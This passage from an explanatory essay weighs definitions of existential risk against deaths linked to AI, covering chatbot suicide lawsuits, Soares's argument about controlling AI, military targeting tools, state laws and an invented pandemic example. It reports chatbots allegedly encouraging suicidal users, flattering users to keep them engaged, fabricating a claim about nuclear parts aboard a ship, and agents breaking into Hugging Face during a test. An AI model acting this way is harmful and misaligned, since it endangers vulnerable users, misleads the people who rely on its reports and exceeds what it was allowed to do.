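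The evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered subjects such as democracy and civil rights. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

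*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that warnings about extinction don't distract individuals from AI's present harms. It leaves open how the warnings affect institutions, including their funding and the attention of regulators. The forum analysis did look at institutions, but it covered only a few months and could not show what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. Ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms, but nobody knows whether they would have given more or less without the warnings.

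## Deaths linked to AI and how each definition classes them, 2023–2026

The dispute about attention is partly about people who have died. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. Since then families, journalists and American state governments have linked many more deaths to AI, mostly suicides but also some killings. None came close to threatening humanity, but people who fear extinction from AI and people who think that fear is exaggerated have both cited them.

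### What families allege and what officials have found

Megan Garcia of Florida filed one of the first lawsuits in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after growing attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters. She alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle her case and four others. The settlements were "in principle" and still needed a court's approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

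The parties did not disclose the terms. A settlement ends a case before a court rules on causation, so it neither confirms nor refutes the families' claims. A court may never rule on them, since Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot became his "suicide coach". OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, the company said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's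 court filing, which attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

Other families have sued over the deaths of adults. The mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, makes similar allegations, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, alleges that her daughter told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts some 41 times and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service. When Carrier's mother sued in June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

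Some of the dead were not the people using the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was spying on him. People are also suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss the Florida claims, arguing that they have no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In the Canadian cases it argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

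Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. Alongside teenagers' deaths, the complaints cite "rogue" AI agents, including those that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026. Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

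By late November 2026, the reported rulings in these cases were procedural, and none held that a chatbot had caused a death. In April, for example, a federal judge let suits by the estates of Soelberg and his mother both continue, deciding only that they differed enough to do so, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families in San Francisco as still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

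Officials have made findings in a few of the deaths, but the findings are limited. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after tapering off her anti-seizure drug. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule. The county medical examiner determined that she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a post-mortem test found very little of the drug in her blood. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing it. The examiner's finding does not settle whether OpenAI is to blame, and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* notes that no court has ruled on the parents' allegations.

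The closest thing to an official finding about a suicide is a second-hand account of what police concluded. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His family says that police investigators named long exposure to personalised, AI-generated discussion as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the family, announced the case in a press release. If the police did conclude this, it is stronger evidence than a legal complaint, but it doesn't establish that he would have lived without the conversations.

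### What the number of cases can show

On the most common account of harm, a chatbot harmed someone who died only if that person would have been better off without it. No one can observe what would have happened without it. To find out whether chatbots cause suicides in general, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, and the lawsuits contain no such comparison.

OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If these users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, which the World Health Organization puts at about nine per 100,000 people a year, about 80,000 of them would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot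 show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total. Vaile Wright, a psychologist quoted by NPR, thinks that they help some people and endanger others.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a recent paper arguing that extensive chatbot use can be linked to psychological harm and suicide. The causation could run in either direction, because people in despair may use chatbots more. NPR tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" while her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The chatbot might have kept her from seeking help, or she might have told nobody even without it.

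Transcripts are better evidence about a single case than the number of cases is about the overall pattern. A reader can see what the chatbot wrote and judge whether a responsible adult would have written the same thing to a child, but cannot tell from the transcript what the child would have done without the chatbot.

### Deaths as a warning about later systems

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is among the people most convinced that AI will end humanity. He told Mounk, a political scientist, that superintelligence is AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, and that if anyone builds it, the most likely outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

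Soares discussed Adam Raine's case in an interview with the *Guardian* in September 2025, about two weeks after the family sued. Milmo (2025), in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, reports that he saw the case as a sign of fundamental problems with controlling the technology. Soares argued that chatbots that drive teenagers to suicide are not behaving as their creators wanted.

Companies train a chatbot on enormous amounts of text and reward the answers they like, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they discover much of what it will do only afterwards. Soares therefore expects that if OpenAI could not prevent ChatGPT from encouraging a suicidal boy, developers would have at least as much trouble with a system far more capable than themselves, and would get no second attempt.

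This does not depend on whether the Raines win. Even if Adam would have died anyway, the conversations could still show ChatGPT producing replies that OpenAI never intended. But the replies must have been unintended, and some of OpenAI's critics deny that they were. Oregon alleges in a suit filed in November 2026 that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook users, partly by telling them what they wanted to hear, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). If so, ChatGPT behaved roughly as OpenAI designed it to, and Adam's case is evidence of greed more than of lost control.

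The two readings may be more similar than they look. A company could deliberately train a chatbot to please people without foreseeing that it would also go along with a teenager's despair. Soares could say he fears exactly this, because a system that pursues the goal its makers chose can still do something they would have forbidden.

The inference from chatbots to superintelligence is much weaker. ChatGPT's failures injure people one at a time, so developers can study them and try again. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in Wan's case, from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, and says that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help. But the repairs have been incomplete. Oregon cites a test in which Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, gave the teenage version of ChatGPT more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25%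 of cases, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource.

The record so far includes both failures of control and partial corrections. It gives some support to the claim that developers cannot fully predict their systems, but very little evidence about whether a future failure would kill everyone. To show that it would, Soares needs arguments about the goals and abilities a superintelligent system would have.

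Soares compares Raine's death to a small meteor impact, and extinction to an impact that could kill everybody. In this view, people can learn from the death even though it is not the first part of the larger disaster. An argument of this kind only works if somebody has already been hurt, or nearly hurt. Soares's example is a death, so the argument cannot assume that AI has had no victims.

### Deaths as the danger itself

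By September 2026, a group of former AI workers had started a new public debate about extinction. Branko Marcetic thinks the debate is in many ways beside the point. In his Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), he argues that AI is already doing immense harm, though it is nowhere near superintelligence, because people are forcing flawed, error-prone software into almost every part of life.

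His deadliest examples are military. One is an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Citing a Bloomberg report, he writes that Central Command staff used Maven, an AI tool from the company Palantir, to do hours of targeting work in minutes, and assumed it would catch any errors. The other is Israel's destruction of Gaza. Citing the magazine *+972*, he says AI targeting was "at the heart" of it.

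Marcetic's judgment about what caused the deaths goes beyond these journalists' accounts of how military staff worked. The software changed what happened to the girls if an hour of human checking would have revealed the mistake, but not if Central Command staff would have chosen the same target by the older, slower method. People chose to rely on the tool and people ordered the attack, so he is more careful when he calls trust in Maven "a major part" of the chain of decisions than when he says AI was "directly responsible" for mass deaths.

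Marcetic also describes an incident in which nobody died. In spring 2026 an American analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot fabricated a claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said AI had "almost started a war". Marcetic adds that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the survival of the species.

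Under the definitions of existential risk, the ship incident matters more than the school strike, because the false report may have slightly raised the probability of a nuclear war for a few hours, even though it killed nobody. The strike killed many people without noticeably changing humanity's prospects. If CNN's source was not exaggerating, the false report is a good example of an existential risk factor. The added risk could still have been very small, since most boardings at sea do not lead to war and most wars between nuclear powers might stop short of extinction.

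Marcetic thinks people should investigate what happened at Hugging Face, and he does not say that the future dangers are imaginary. Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing, and suspects insiders of promoting it because a technology that could destroy humanity sounds worth a huge investment. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little support to his claim about distraction, at least for individual readers.

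Marcetic and Soares can agree about every death and still disagree about what follows from them. Soares wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which does not yet exist. That ban would not have saved anyone in Iran, and companies could still build superintelligence if militaries stopped using chatbots for targeting. Marcetic seems to use "destruction" in his title to mean the destruction of particular people and institutions, a claim that does not depend on a forecast. The title would be false if the word meant an existential catastrophe.

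### Laws that count deaths

Companies need to know when a law applies to them, so a legal definition has to be more precise than the philosophers' "a large fraction" of humanity's future. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of the most capable AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

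The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar category, "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

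Suicides linked to chatbots would probably never reach either threshold, however many there were. If 500 people died after separate conversations, their deaths would count as 500 incidents with one death each under California's definition. None of the kinds of behaviour it lists clearly describes a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user. Families can still seek a remedy under other laws. Oregon, for instance, is suing under its consumer protection law and for negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. The Iranian school strike may have killed more than 50 people at once, but humans ordered it, and California's definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

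A danger could meet California's definition and be nowhere near existential, since fifty people are about one in every 160 million now alive. A permanent dictatorship that took power with the help of AI and killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord, but it would not meet California's threshold for deaths. Both kinds of definition use "risk" for something that may happen, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition before it has killed anyone, and does not stop posing one once it has.

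The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a federal law that requires the government to assess and plan for such risks, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could significantly harm civilization or set it back worldwide. A permanent dictatorship therefore falls outside existential risk under the Act, though it could be a global catastrophic risk. Neither definition sets a number of deaths or requires that no one has died yet.

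### One pandemic, three definitions

An outbreak that gets steadily worse is a better test of the definitions than the AI cases, because it has many victims and might also end in catastrophe. The numbers here are invented. A new virus spreads through a world of eight billion people. The chance of a permanent collapse of civilization is 1% when the virus has killed 10 million people, 40% when it has killed 2 billion, and 70% when it has killed 6 billion. In one out of ten permanent collapses, everyone dies. In the rest, scattered survivors never rebuild. A future in which humanity recovers is worth 100, and a permanent collapse of either kind is worth 0.

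On the extinction definition, the chance of catastrophe is a tenth of the chance of collapse, so it rises from 0.1% to 4% and then 7%. All three stages carry an existential risk, but no catastrophe has occurred at any of them, because 2 billion people remain even after 6 billion deaths. Even the first-stage risk is substantial, since a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to almost 8 million expected deaths among the people still alive, not many fewer than the virus has already caused.

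The expected-value definition classes the last stage differently. The future was worth 100 before the outbreak, and its expected value falls to 99, then 60, then 30. If an existential catastrophe means losing more than half of that original value, the pandemic becomes one somewhere between 2 billion and 6 billion deaths. By the last stage, the survivors have been through an existential catastrophe that took 70 points, and they still face an existential risk because they could lose the other 30.

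That verdict depends on treating the pandemic as one event. Suppose a historian divides it into three waves and applies the same test to each. The first wave reduces the expected value from 100 to 99, a loss of 1%. The second reduces it from 99 to 60, a loss of about 39%. The third reduces it from 60 to 30, a loss of exactly half, when the test requires more than half. So no single wave counts as an existential catastrophe, although the whole pandemic does, with a loss of 70%. If the test required a loss of 90%, a threshold Greaves also considers reasonable, the whole pandemic would not count either.

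Under the definition based on humanity's potential, it is hard to know what the 40% and the 70% describe. They might describe a future that still depends on what the survivors do next. In that case, humanity's potential is in danger but not yet lost, and there is a risk without a catastrophe. Ord allows for a remote chance of recovery after a catastrophe, but 30% is too high to count as remote.

The percentages might instead describe ignorance of something already settled. Perhaps the virus has left nearly all the survivors unable to have children, and doctors will need ten years to find out. In that case the catastrophe has either happened already or is not going to happen through infertility, and billions of living people cannot tell which. They would be right to speak of a risk, because that is what their evidence supports, and some of them might already be living after the catastrophe.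 (If potential simply means expected value, as Greaves recommends, the answers are the same as in the last column of the table.)

| Deaths so far (invented) | Chance of permanent collapse (invented) | Extinction definition | Potential definition | Expected-value definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | Risk only | Risk; also a catastrophe if collapse is already unavoidable | Risk only |
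| 2 billion | 40% | Risk only | Risk; also a catastrophe if collapse is already unavoidable | Risk only |
| 6 billion | 70% | Risk only | Risk; also a catastrophe if collapse is already unavoidable | Both |

None of the stages is classed as "neither". A stage would be classed that way only if the virus could not lead to extinction or permanent collapse, however many people it killed. Deaths from the pandemic do not disqualify it as a risk under any of the definitions.

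If three-quarters of humanity dies and the survivors rebuild, no existential catastrophe has occurred under the extinction definition. Bostrom would presumably describe a global disaster from which humanity recovered. Under the expected-value definition, there was an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

### Classifying the dead

A death can be part of an existential catastrophe, or part of an early stage of a process that later becomes one. The harm that caused the death can be a risk factor for such a catastrophe. A death can also be evidence about a danger without adding to it. These categories overlap, and many deaths fit none of them.

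The chatbot deaths are evidence of existential risk if Soares is right that they reveal a problem with controlling AI. They are not plausibly a risk factor in themselves, since a few dozen deaths do not weaken civilization, though having hundreds of millions of people depend on the same chatbots might. They could count as an early stage of an existential catastrophe only if harms like them eventually added up to an irreversible collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. If Oregon is right that the problem is a company that put profit first, the deaths may instead be evidence of how AI companies behave when making a product safer means losing users.

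COVID-19 killed many more people than the virus in the example had at its first stage. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Civilization did not collapse, so the pandemic was neither an existential catastrophe nor an early stage of one. It provided evidence about how governments respond to a new disease. It may also be a risk factor if the distrust it left behind makes people less willing to cooperate in a worse outbreak, or it may reduce the risk if people learned from it.

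The complete destruction of an Indigenous people is the hardest case to classify, because that people's loss was total. Bostrom excludes it from the existential category only because other peoples survived. It could still be part of an existential catastrophe if enough of the future's value depended on there being many different peoples. Schuster and Woods would also treat it as evidence of what people are capable of.

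| Case | Classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot deaths | Evidence, if they reveal a problem of control; otherwise none of these | An early stage, if many such harms led to a permanent collapse |
| COVID-19 | Evidence | Also a risk factor, if lasting distrust makes a worse pandemic harder to contain |
| Destruction of an Indigenous people | Evidence of what people are capable of; the end of a world for its members, but not the event for humanity | Part of the event, if the loss of many peoples destroyed most of the value of humanity's future |
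| Invented pandemic, 10 million or 2 billion dead | An early stage, if permanent collapse follows | Evidence, and perhaps a risk factor, if humanity recovers |
| Invented pandemic, 6 billion dead | The event, on the expected-value definition with a threshold of one half | An early stage at most, on the extinction definition |
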